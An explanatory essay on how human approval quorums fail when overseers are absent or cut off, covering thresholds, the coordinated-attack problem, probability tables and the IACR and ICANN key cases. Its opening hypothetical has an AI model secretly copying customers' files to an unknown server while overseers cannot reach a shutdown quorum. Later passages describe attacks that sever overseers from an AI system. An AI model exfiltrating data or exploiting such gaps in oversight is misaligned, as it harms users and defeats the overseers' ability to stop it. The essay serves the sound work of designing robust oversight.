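# How human oversight quorums fail when overseers are separated or cut off

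## What an oversight quorum is and the ways it can be cut off

An oversight quorum is the set of people who must agree before an action counts as authorised. Organisations that run dangerous systems often require one so that nobody can decide alone. For example, two officers must turn keys before a missile can be launched from its silo. Banks and other companies have similar rules, such as requiring two employees to open a vault or two signatures on a cheque. A quorum works as long as its members can reach one another and the system they oversee. When they can't, the rule still applies, and the outcome depends on how its designers chose to treat a missing response, if they considered it at all.

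A hypothetical company has a panel of three: the head of safety, the head of security and a director from outside the firm. All three must approve before the company releases a new AI model or shuts down one already in service. On the morning a new model is due for release, the model in service starts copying customers' files to an unknown server while the head of safety is on an eleven-hour flight with no connection. The other two want to hold the release and shut down the running model. They can hold the release by doing nothing, since the new model stays locked without three approvals. But they are one approval short of shutting down the running model, so the copying continues until the plane lands.

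Each member of the panel is an overseer, a person with formal authority to approve, refuse or stop an action of a system. A threshold of k of n means that any k of the n overseers are enough for a valid decision. The panel's threshold is three of three, so every member also holds a veto, the power to block or cancel what the others have approved. The passenger on the plane is using that veto without knowing it. The system's default on silence is what it does when no valid decision arrives in time. Under the company's one rule, the default for the release is that it does not happen, which is safe, but the default for the shutdown is that the model keeps running, which is dangerous.

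In a similar failure in 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its election for officers. It uses Helios, a voting system in which a set of trustees must jointly decrypt the result. According to the association's explanation, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, three trustees each held a share of the key, all three shares were needed, and one trustee had irretrievably lost theirs. The association held a second vote from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). It had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to read the ballots. According to heise online's *WTF*, it had considered collusion a much greater danger than locking itself out, and it afterwards lowered the threshold to two of three.

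This was a lockout, a failure in which people cannot take a justified action because too few overseers are within reach. It was mild because the members could vote again, with a delay of about five weeks. The invented company cannot go back and redo its morning.

Mathematics enforced the cryptographers' rule, so no official could have waived it. The classic way to build such a rule comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but any sixth scientist can. That takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir used a curve instead of locks. For a threshold of two, the secret number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives one point on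 the line. Any two members can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone gives no information about the secret because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. A threshold of k uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

Shamir also warned that when a group must act by mutual consent, each member's veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". If a quorum requires k of n members, any k can act and any n − k + 1 can prevent action, whether they refuse or are merely absent because of a lost key or a long flight. Blocking takes one member in a three-of-three quorum and two in a two-of-three quorum.

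### Why more than one person must agree

Organisations accept this drawback because a single decision-maker can be wrong, give in to threats, or deliberately harm the organisation. The usual remedy is the two-person rule, under which nobody can access an asset or carry out an action alone. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, lists the rule as "dual authorization" and describes it as a way to reduce the threat from insiders. Because two insiders may still conspire, NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty among different people.

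The two-person rule is older than the nuclear missiles that made it famous. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes an early form in the bullion shipments of a British railway. In 1855 the company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. It kept one key in London and the other in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train between them could open a safe. Thieves defeated this arrangement by copying the London key from a wax impression supplied by railway staff and the Folkestone key from an unlocked cupboard.

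Pedersen also describes two modern robberies in which keyholders gave in to threats. At a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee working with the robbers identified the two guards to them, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, a gang threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials who held vault keys. The two men went to work as usual the next day, not knowing how their families were, and let the gang in after closing time.

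The right people opened both vaults with the right keys, but both openings were unauthorised actions because they went ahead without the free agreement that the rule exists to secure. No lock can check for that agreement. The cases prove that a two-person rule can fail under coercion, but they can't show how often it does, because Pedersen chose cases where the rule failed, and thefts that it deterred leave no police record.

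### Starting and stopping

A start decision lets something dangerous begin, and a stop decision halts it. Requiring more overseers to agree makes a wrongful start rarer but a needed stop harder. Suppose each of three overseers would wrongly approve a dangerous start one time in twenty and is out of reach one time in twenty. (This example uses invented numbers and treats each overseer's errors and absences as independent of the others'.) If all three must agree, a wrongful start requires all three to err, which happens in about one case in 8,000. A needed stop fails whenever anyone is missing, which happens in about one case in seven. If any one overseer may act alone, a wrongful start happens in about one case in seven, and a needed stop fails in about one case in 8,000.

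The multiplication relies on the overseers being independent. The Belfast gang broke that independence by taking control of both keyholders on the same night. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault removes several supposedly independent overseers or channels at once. Such a failure can make a high threshold much weaker than the multiplication suggests.

Safety engineers have long used opposite rules for starting something dangerous and for stopping it. The two keys for a missile launch are too far apart for one person to turn both. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, a stop begins with "a single human action". It must always be available and override the machine's other functions. The person who presses the button does not have to weigh the consequences, because the designers must already have ensured that the machine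 stops without creating new hazards. Resetting the button must not restart the machine.

The same asymmetry applies to whole crews on American offshore oil and gas rigs. BSEE, the federal regulator, introduced a "stop work authority" in 2013. The current text, reproduced in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* (2025), gives all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. Anyone who receives notice to stop must comply immediately. Restarting also takes only one person, but it must be the person on the facility with "ultimate work authority", meaning the final say over its operations, who must first determine that the danger is absent or past. In its advice on dual authorisation, NIST similarly asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or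 environmental safety demands an immediate response.

Letting any one person stop a system does not always make it safer. ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and an AI system that doses patients or balances a power grid could plausibly fall into that class. Someone who can stop a system alone can also use that power to sabotage it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that overseers' login credentials are an attractive target because overseers need far-reaching privileges. If one set of credentials is enough to shut a system down, an attacker needs to steal only one. The invented company therefore had some reason to require a panel for shutdown. Its error was to demand unanimity, as it did for a release, without considering which state would be less harmful to be stuck in.

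### Five kinds of separation

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as deliberate activity to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, often within an organisation that spreads the work over several people and levels. Overseers who work this way depend on their links to one another, to the machine and to the facts. Those links can break in at least five ways:

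- A member is missing. An IACR trustee loses a key, and the remaining two can talk as much as they like without reaching three.
- The group is split. A cable fault leaves two overseers in London and one in Singapore, all at their desks, with no line between the cities. Engineers call such a break a partition.
- The group is intact but has lost the machine. Three overseers in one room vote unanimously for a shutdown, and the command cannot get out of the building.
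- Messages arrive late or travel one way. The overseers watch the system misbehave on their screens, while their orders take an hour to reach it or vanish without acknowledgement.
- The members can talk, but each lacks the facts needed to judge. One sees individual outputs, another sees monthly averages, a third reads the complaints, and nobody sees enough to vote for a stop.

An overseer who hears nothing from a colleague cannot tell whether the colleague is ill, has lost the connection or is still thinking. The difference matters because a colleague who is ill will not act, while one who has lost the connection may be giving contrary orders.

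Overseers who lose their connection to an AI system cannot intervene, even if they all agree that they should. Ditz and colleagues consider how this could happen when overseers work remotely and an attacker targets their network, for instance by flooding it with traffic. The overseers then lose what the paper calls causal power, one of four conditions for effective oversight that it takes from earlier research. The others are epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the effects of intervening), self-control (acting free of threats or exhaustion) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A quorum mainly helps with the last two, since one frightened or corrupt overseer cannot reach the threshold alone. It does little for epistemic access or causal power. Three overseers who are cut off from the system have no more power over it than one. The analysis is a threat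 model, a systematic list of possible attacks on a generic design, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often attackers exploit it.

Missing facts are harder to notice than a lost connection, because the overseers can still talk to one another. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems", and they count coordination among the overseers as part of the capacity to intervene. Dividing the work helps because a frontline operator, a domain expert and a developer notice different problems, but it can also leave each of them waiting for another to speak. When the researchers tried their framework on an AI hiring tool with two designated overseers, they identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. This was a paper exercise, not an observation of people at work, but it suggests that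 an extra member will not always contribute a judgement of their own.

All five separations lead most directly to lockout. They also lead indirectly to unauthorised action, through the remedies designers adopt to prevent lockout. A company can appoint deputies, let the remaining members decide once a colleague drops out of contact, or set a timeout after which silence counts as an answer. Any of these would have helped the two overseers whose colleague was on the plane. They would also help a rogue member who could never have persuaded the other two, because that member would only have to make sure the others couldn't be reached.

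## Why people linked by an unreliable channel cannot be sure they agree

If the channel between two overseers can lose messages, no number of confirmations will make both of them certain that they are about to act together. So overseers who cannot interpret a colleague's silence cannot get this certainty by asking for confirmation of every message. Computer scientists proved this in the 1970s with a story about two generals.

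Two generals are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have not yet planned an attack, and they can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them. Gray used the problem in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) to illustrate a difficulty with databases, in which several computers must all record a transaction or all discard it. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that Akkoyunlu and colleagues had described the same problem under another name in 1975. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), this was the first problem about distributed systems to be proved unsolvable.

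Overseers are in the generals' position when each controls part of an action and doing only part of it is worse than doing nothing. For example, an AI system might run in two data centres, with an overseer at each who can switch off only that centre. Switching off both stops the system, but switching off only one leaves the other running without the safety checks that ran in the centre that was shut down.

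### Removing the last message

Suppose general A sends the message "attack at dawn" and B receives it. B can't safely attack yet, because A doesn't know that the message arrived and may stay in camp. B therefore sends a confirmation, and A receives it. A will attack only if the confirmation arrived, but B doesn't know whether it did. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A is in doubt again, because whoever sends the last message can't know whether it got through.

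Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no cleverer exchange avoids this. They assume that any messenger may fail to arrive, that each general follows fixed rules based on the messages received and the time, and that neither attacks if no message arrives at all. The rules must also guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone. The proof then runs as follows:

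1. Suppose that some exchange does lead to a joint attack. Of all such exchanges, take the one in which the fewest messages arrive.
2. Look at the last message to arrive, and say that A sent it. A hears nothing afterwards, so A's information is the same whether the message arrives or not. A attacks either way.
3. Now let the enemy capture that messenger and every later one. A still attacks. Because the rules never allow a lone attack, B must attack too, without having received the message.
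4. This is a joint attack with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of the shortest exchange in step 1. The only escape would be an exchange in which no message arrives, and in that case neither general attacks.

So generals who insist on a guarantee of agreement never attack, even when every messenger gets through. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, adding more generals doesn't make the problem easier, and the only way to guarantee agreement is to fix the outcome in advance.

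### Common knowledge

The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact, as Halpern and Moses illustrate with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads.

In the version with two children, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no however many times he asks. But if he first announces, in front of both, that at least one of them is muddy, they both answer no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Bob reasons the same way.

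The father told Alice and Bob something each could already see, but because he told them together, each now knows that the other knows it. The news would have been useless if he had told each child separately. Similarly, if a company phones its overseers one by one with the same warning, each hears it without knowing whether the others have.

A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge. If the rules never allow a lone attack, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of this knowledge, so no finite number of messages is enough.

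Halpern and Moses's theorem is broader than the story. If a channel may lose any message, a fact can be common knowledge after a successful exchange only if it would also have been common knowledge with no messages delivered. The proof again removes messages one at a time, starting with the last. Facts that don't depend on messages can still become common knowledge. If everyone has access to the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

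Uncertain delays also prevent common knowledge, even if every message arrives. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and it doesn't state when it was sent. The sender must wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell which delay occurred, and so must wait another second to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of certainty requires more waiting, so common knowledge would take forever. Real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking nobody can gain new common knowledge through them. Halpern and Moses accept that this applies even to people listening to an announcement in the same room.

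### Weaker kinds of agreement

A standard that nobody can ever meet can't be what ordinary cooperation requires. Halpern and Moses respond that full common knowledge is necessary only for actions that must be exactly simultaneous, and they define three weaker states that support looser coordination:

- Common knowledge within a time window. Everyone comes to know the fact within, say, two seconds of one another, and everyone knows that this will happen, and so on. It is enough for actions that may be up to two seconds apart.
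- Eventual common knowledge. Everyone will come to know the fact at some time, with no limit on the delay. It is enough if all must act but none need hurry.
- Timestamped common knowledge. Everyone knows the fact when their own clock shows a stated time. A message might include the words "sent at 14:00, will reach you by 14:05", and both sides treat its content as settled when their own clocks show 14:05.

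For the overseers at the two data centres, a gap of two seconds would probably be harmless, so the first of these would serve them well, but they can have it only if the channel guarantees delivery. Removing the deadline helps if messages are merely slow. If messages may be lost, however, Halpern and Moses also prove that no rules can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too, except rules under which neither ever attacks.

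Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, think that the usual definition of common knowledge is at fault. Under that definition, tiny variations in internet delay prevent anything said in a video meeting from being common knowledge when the meeting ends. Their alternative ties each person's knowledge to an event instead of a shared instant. When sending a message, the sender knows that the receiver will know its content on receiving it, and that the receiver will also know then that the sender knew this when sending it, and so on. By this definition, a note carried by a pigeon that takes seven to eight hours creates common knowledge, provided that pigeons always arrive.

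They apply this definition to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who takes between one and two hours to arrive. The first general can prepare once the emissary leaves, and the second once the emissary arrives, although neither has an accurate clock. The example explicitly assumes that the emissary is certain to arrive. Their definition removes an oddity about timing, but the impossibility result for lossy channels still holds.

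### The electronic mail game

Generals can fail to act together even if they don't need a guarantee and would accept a small risk of attacking alone for a large enough likely gain. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) found this result for players who weigh risks in this way.

Two players each choose A, the safe action, or B, the risky one. The situation is usually ordinary, in which case both do best if both play A. Sometimes there is an emergency, and then both do best if both play B. Rubinstein wrote M for the gain from choosing well together and L for the loss to a player who chooses B alone, with L greater than M. In this example M is 10 and L is 20:

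| Choices | Payoffs in an ordinary situation | Payoffs in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 10 each | 0 each |
| Both play B | 0 each | 10 each |
| One plays A, the other B | 0 for A, −20 for B | 0 for A, −20 for B |

Only player 1 learns which situation the players are in. If it is an emergency, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, and the computers keep replying to each other until a message is lost. Each message has the same small chance, e, of being lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and then chooses.

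Consider player 1 when the computer has sent one message and no reply has come. This can happen in two ways. The message was lost, which has a chance of e, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has a chance of (1 − e) × e. The chance that the message itself was lost is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e).

If the channel loses one message in ten and player 1 gets no reply, the chance that player 1's message was lost is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or about 0.53. Before waiting for a reply, player 1 would have put that chance at only 0.1. The chance after no reply is above one half however reliable the channel is, because a reply can be lost only if the first message arrived.

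Now suppose that an emergency occurs one time in five, and that player 1 plays A when there isn't one. The reasoning climbs from the players with the least information to those with the most:

1. Player 2 has received nothing. Either the situation is ordinary (a chance of 0.8), or there is an emergency and the first message was lost (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). It is about 98% likely that the situation is ordinary and player 1 is playing A, so player 2 plays A.
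2. Player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back. With a chance of 0.53, player 2 received nothing and is playing A. Even if player 2 would certainly play B otherwise, B is worth 0.53 × (−20) + 0.47 × 10, or about −5.8. A is worth 0, so player 1 plays A.
3. Player 2 has received that message, replied, and heard nothing more. With a chance of 0.53 the reply was lost, which puts player 1 in the position of step 2, playing A. The same sum applies, so player 2 plays A.

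The same reasoning applies to a player who has sent two messages, three, or fifty, so neither player ever plays B. In an emergency the computers send ten messages on average, so usually both players know about the emergency, know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels. They still play A, even though both would gain if they both played B.

*Faulty Communication* extends this conclusion to messages with more realistic timing, and to groups of more than two people who hold open meetings but never all meet together. A panel of three overseers who confer only in pairs could therefore have the same difficulty.

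### How far this applies to human overseers

The result depends on the stakes. In step 2, A is the better choice only if L is greater than (1 − e) × M, so the loss from acting alone must be roughly as large as the gain from acting together, or larger. If the loss were 5 instead of 20, B would have an expected payoff of about 2.1 for player 1 after an unanswered message, and the chain of reasoning would fail at its second link. Rubinstein's game might therefore describe two officers who would each start a war by acting alone, but it does not describe two managers who risk only an awkward meeting.

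Under his payoffs, a player can also abandon a partner without loss, since whoever plays A gets 0 even when the other plays B and loses 20. Overseers of the same system would usually share the damage. Suppose instead that both players lose 20 when their choices differ, and that they have agreed that player 2 will play B on receiving any message. If player 1 hears nothing back, the expected payoff from playing B is still −5.8. But playing A now carries a 0.47 chance of leaving player 2 to act alone, which gives an expected payoff of about −9.5, so player 1 does better to play B. An agreement of this kind is stable once both players rely on it, but mutual inaction is stable too, so they do have to make the agreement.

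The long chain of reasoning is also open to doubt. After fifteen messages, a player holds back only because of what the other would do after fourteen, which depends on what the first would do after slightly fewer, and so on down to none. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that such models predict failure where acting together would be rational. He blames their hidden assumptions, in particular that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Without that assumption, a player may reasonably expect a colleague to act after fifteen messages.

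With the payoffs in the table, L / (L + M) is 20/30, so B is worthwhile if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to play B. For generals whose possible losses are finite, Gonczarowski and Moses similarly replace common knowledge with common p-belief. This means that everyone thinks the fact is at least p likely to be true, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. This seems to me much closer to how people decide than certainty at every level. Laboratory experiments can test how many levels people use.

 

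Some practical remedies work by giving up the guarantee. General A can send three messengers with the same order and attack at dawn regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, A attacks alone one time in a thousand. Halpern and Moses confirm that rules with a high chance of success are possible under suitable assumptions about message loss, but those assumptions are the weak point. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the chance of delivery is often hard to determine in the situations the generals stand for. A severed cable is a common-cause failure that stops all three copies at once, and an attacker can choose when to cut it.

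Confirmations can even do harm, because someone who expects a reply and doesn't get one has reason to doubt that their message arrived. If the computers in Rubinstein's game sent a single message and no replies, player 1 would learn nothing from silence and would put the chance of delivery at 0.9, so B would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Player 2 would play B on receiving the message, and the two players would succeed in nine emergencies out of ten. Overseers can still use confirmations to decide whether to send another copy, but they should agree beforehand that nobody will wait for the last one before acting.

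An alarm that goes to every overseer at once is better than one that the first to notice must pass on. In Rubinstein's game, one player learns of the emergency and has to tell the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can take the risky joint action if the chance of losing a message is low enough, given the payoffs. In the example above, the limit on that chance is one in three if the mediator's two messages fail independently.

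Agreement is also possible under some limits on how messages can be lost. The classic proof allows for the loss of every message, and *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) points out that textbooks rarely discuss how drastic this assumption is. If both overseers knew that their line never lost more than two messages in a row, sending three copies would give them certainty. They could know this about a well-tested line with ordinary faults, but could hardly know it about a line under attack.

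If overseers make a plan beforehand, the assumption that nobody acts without a message no longer holds. If the overseers at the two data centres agree on Monday to switch off at six on Friday, they need no messages on Friday, only clocks that agree closely enough. But the plan can't respond to news. If they add "unless one of us calls it off", the cancellation can get lost, and one may switch off while the other doesn't. They can still choose which mistake a lost message leads to. If an unwanted shutdown is less harmful than a missed one, they should shut down by default when no message arrives.

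Many oversight quorums avoid the generals' problem because no member can carry out half the action. The invented company's panel sends its approvals to a machine that does nothing until it has enough of them. An overseer who approves alone therefore loses little, unlike a general who attacks alone. The members may not know whether the threshold has been reached, but they can't leave the system half stopped. However, their votes must reach the machine, and whoever controls the machine controls the decision. If several computers share the counting for safety, they have to agree with one another, so the impossibility results for computer consensus apply to them.

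If one overseer can order a stop alone, the overseers don't need to agree. The one ordering the stop doesn't have to know what colleagues know, or whether they are awake. If the order might get lost, the overseer can send it repeatedly, since another order does no harm to a system that has already stopped. The overseer may remain unsure whether the system has stopped, but nobody else's action depends on knowing that. The channel to the system still has to work at least once.

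## How many members a quorum can lose

A quorum that needs k of its n members can still act when n − k of them are missing. The invented company's three-of-three panel couldn't act if anyone was missing. A two-of-three panel could have shut down the running model without the member on the plane, but an attacker would need to win over only two people to misuse it. We can use probability to calculate the size of both effects if one member's absence or corruption is independent of another's.

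### The chance of reaching enough people

Suppose that each of n overseers answers in time with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly i of them answer is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. A quorum forms if at least k answer, so its probability is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n:

P(quorum) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

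In a two-of-three panel whose members each answer 95% of the time, the probability that all three answer is 0.95³, or 0.857. The probability that exactly two answer is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135. A quorum therefore forms 99.3% of the time.

The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls enough members to act, through stolen passwords, bribes or threats. If the attacker controls each member with a chance of 1%, the chance of controlling at least two of three is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With these invented inputs, four possible rules compare as follows:

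| Threshold | Quorum forms | Lockout | Attacker controls enough members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 of 3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The best threshold depends on which failure does more harm. Going from three of three to two of three cuts the chance of lockout by 13.5 percentage points and raises the chance of unauthorised action by about 0.03 points. If both chances apply to the same occasion, requiring all three members is better than requiring two only if an unauthorised action would do more than about 450 times as much harm as a lockout. That is plausible for the release of a dangerous AI model, since a lockout would delay the release by a few days. Letting any one member act is better than requiring two if a lockout would do more than about four times as much harm as an unauthorised action.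 Failing to shut a system down could easily do that much more harm than shutting it down needlessly.

A three-of-five quorum can lose two members, instead of the one that a two-of-three quorum can lose, and an attacker needs three members instead of two. This suggests that a designer could make both kinds of failure negligible by continuing to add members and raise the threshold.

### One fault that removes everyone

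The bargain disappears if the members tend to go missing together. Add to the example a 2% chance of a common-cause failure that cuts off all the overseers at once, such as an epidemic, a severed network, or an outage that also disables the tools the responders use to log in. A quorum now forms only if this fault does not occur and enough members answer anyway, so every figure for reachability has to be multiplied by 0.98:

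| Threshold | Quorum forms, independent absences only | Quorum forms, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 84.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.999% | 98.0% |

No panel can do better than 98%, however many members it has. Going from two of three to three of five gains about half a percentage point. Halving the chance of the shared fault would take the two-of-three panel to 98.3%. If a second, separate phone line would halve that chance, it would help more than a fourth overseer.

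Shared weaknesses matter even more for unauthorised action, which is otherwise very unlikely. If there is one chance in a thousand that a single attack captures every member, the chance of unauthorised action under a three-of-three rule rises about a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to about 0.1%.

Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe in *REACTIVE* how this can happen in electronic elections, where trustees hold the keys that decrypt the result. The mathematics assumes that each trustee guards a key independently. In practice, they write, the trustees typically all use the same software, often on devices supplied by someone else, and press the buttons they are told to press. Corrupt software could show every trustee what they expect to see while leaking all their keys. The paper gives no figure for how often this happens, but it makes a chance of one in a thousand look more realistic than one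 in a million.

### The cryptologists' lost key

The lost key voided the votes for seven posts in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Voting had run from 17 October to 16 November, according to the IACR's election page.

The association's three-of-three rule was fragile because of how Helios, its voting system, makes its keys. Each trustee generates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The system combines the public keys into one that encrypts the ballots. The secret that decrypts them is the sum of the trustees' secrets, and nobody computes it. If one trustee's secret is missing, the others reveal nothing about the sum. Benaloh and colleagues call this arrangement even more fragile than a single key, since there are several keys to lose and losing any one makes the ballots impossible to decrypt.

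If each trustee loses a key in one election out of a hundred, a three-of-three election fails about 3% of the time and a two-of-three election about 0.03% of the time. The association lowered the threshold to two of three and promised written procedures for trustees, and its president, Michel Abdalla, replaced the trustee who resigned after losing the key, as Turner reported for the news site Digit.

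Under the new threshold, any two trustees can read the ballots, which the old threshold existed to prevent. Readers commenting on Schneier's post noticed this, and one proposed requiring three of five trustees instead. That rule would still stop two colluding trustees and could work after the loss of two keys, but the association would have to find five trustees who are independent of one another.

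Backups would have been another solution. Suppose each trustee keeps two copies of the key in different places, and each copy has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen. A trustee then loses both copies only once in 10,000 elections, so a three-of-three election fails about 0.03% of the time, as rarely as a two-of-three election without backups. A thief still needs all three keys, and the chance of stealing them is about 0.0008%, nearly forty times smaller than the chance of stealing two of three keys that have no backups. On these assumptions, the association could have kept requiring all three keys with little risk of a failed election. But a second copy doesn't help if the trustee is ill, refuses to cooperate or keeps both copies on the same laptop.

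Thresholds below unanimity also make setup harder. Benaloh and colleagues explain that the trustees must exchange pieces of their keys over secret channels, and must either all be present at once or come back for several rounds. A rule meant to tolerate absences later therefore requires good attendance at the start. The threshold version also takes much more code than the simple Helios method, which fits into a dozen lines that an expert trustee can check on the spot.

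Longer procedures leave more room for error. Benaloh and colleagues found that one published procedure, which should work for any threshold, is insecure if most of the trustees are dishonest. In their example, decryption requires all three trustees, and two of them are dishonest. The two wait for the honest trustee's public contribution and then choose their own so that the combined key is one whose secret they already know. The honest trustee's checks all succeed, and the election appears to have a three-of-three rule when in fact two people can read everything. (Belenios, a voting system whose documentation relies on that procedure, turned out to be safe because it includes an extra proof.)

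Three trustees sitting around a table can also set up a two-of-three rule without any new mathematics. Each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so any two of them hold all three keys between them.

### A key ceremony during a travel ban

The cryptologists lost one key through one person's mistake, but in 2020 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, faced losing most of a quorum through a single cause. Computers use this system (DNS) to find the right server for a name, such as one ending in .com. Digital signatures let them check that the system's answers are authentic, and these signatures depend on a master key for the top level, known as the root.

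Every three months, ICANN's staff and outside key holders meet at one of two secure sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California. There they use the master key to produce signatures for the coming quarter. The key stays inside cryptographic devices, and the key holders bring credentials that help unlock it. Each site has seven key holders, and a ceremony needs at least three. ICANN chooses key holders from around the world so that they cannot easily conspire.

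A three-of-seven quorum can still be met if four members are missing. If each key holder could attend 95% of the time, independently of the others, attendance would fall short about once in 166,000 ceremonies, or once in 40,000 years. It actually fell short after ten years, when the pandemic closed borders in March 2020. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April, and only three of the seven key holders for that site lived in the United States.

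The earlier record was too short to reveal this weakness. All forty ceremonies had a quorum, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 7% per ceremony. The record is therefore very weak evidence about rare events that affect everyone.

A different single fault had already disrupted the February ceremony. Davies, president of the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremonies (PTI), reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a lock failed the day before and a safe would not open even with the correct combination. Drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. More key holders would not have helped, since they would all have been waiting for the same safe.

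Doing nothing in April would have been dangerous. The existing signatures were going to expire, and ICANN expected that from July, computers checking them would reject the directory's answers, causing failures across the internet. The rule of three protected the key against misuse, but it also meant that no new signatures could be made if fewer than three members took part.

ICANN's board approved a plan on 16 April. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranks four options and names a person or body to decide on each move down the list:

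| Option | Who takes part | When to move on, and who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A. Normal ceremony in Culpeper on 23 April | Staff and at least three key holders from any country | PTI's president, if not highly confident that it can go ahead |
| B. Ceremony in Culpeper on another date | Only people based in the US, including all three key holders there | ICANN's president, if not highly confident in it or if it cannot happen by 8 May |
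| C. Ceremony in El Segundo | Los Angeles staff, without the required key holders in the room | ICANN's board, if it cannot happen by 19 June |
| D. Stop signing the root | Nobody | Last resort |

The plan's strength is that nobody had to guess what a colleague's silence meant, because each option had a condition for giving up on it, and the middle two also had a date. The dates left time to try the next option before the signatures expired. ICANN also considered what to do if one problem blocked more than one fallback option, for example if the company that owns the buildings closed them, governments banned gatherings, or ICANN's own staff fell ill.

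Option B shows that a quorum can lose its whole margin without any change in the rule. The ceremony required three of the seven key holders, but four were stuck abroad, so all three of the others had to attend. According to the plan, this left no margin for absences. If each holder had the 95% chance of attending used above, such a ceremony would fail about one time in seven. Only two of the three could come on 23 April.

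Option D would have required network operators worldwide to switch off the signature checks at short notice. ICANN expected that many would not do so in time, and that the attempt might permanently destroy trust in the signatures.

ICANN held the ceremony in El Segundo on the original date. Four key holders, one more than the minimum, had handed their credentials to staff who acted as surrogates. ICANN said it had sent the credentials separately to different employees in the Los Angeles area. Seven people worked in the secure facility, while the key holders followed remotely and could take part.

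The surrogates met the required count but not its purpose. The rule spread the credentials among outsiders in different places so that misuse would require several independent people to agree. The surrogates who now held the credentials lived in the same area and worked for the organisation that ran the ceremony. Dividing the credentials among employees protected the key from one dishonest employee, but gave little protection against an order from their employer or pressure on the employer from a court or government. In terms of the calculation, ICANN kept k at three but introduced a common cause that could sway all the surrogates at once.

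The key holders did keep some control. Each of them had to agree to hand over the credentials, so they decided in advance instead of in the room. After that they could object to what they saw on the video link, but they could no longer withhold the credentials the staff needed. ICANN tried to make up for this with an outside auditor, a public live stream and published recordings. These measures make misuse easy to detect, which deters people who expect to be held to account. However, the measures cannot physically stop a ceremony as an absent key holder can.

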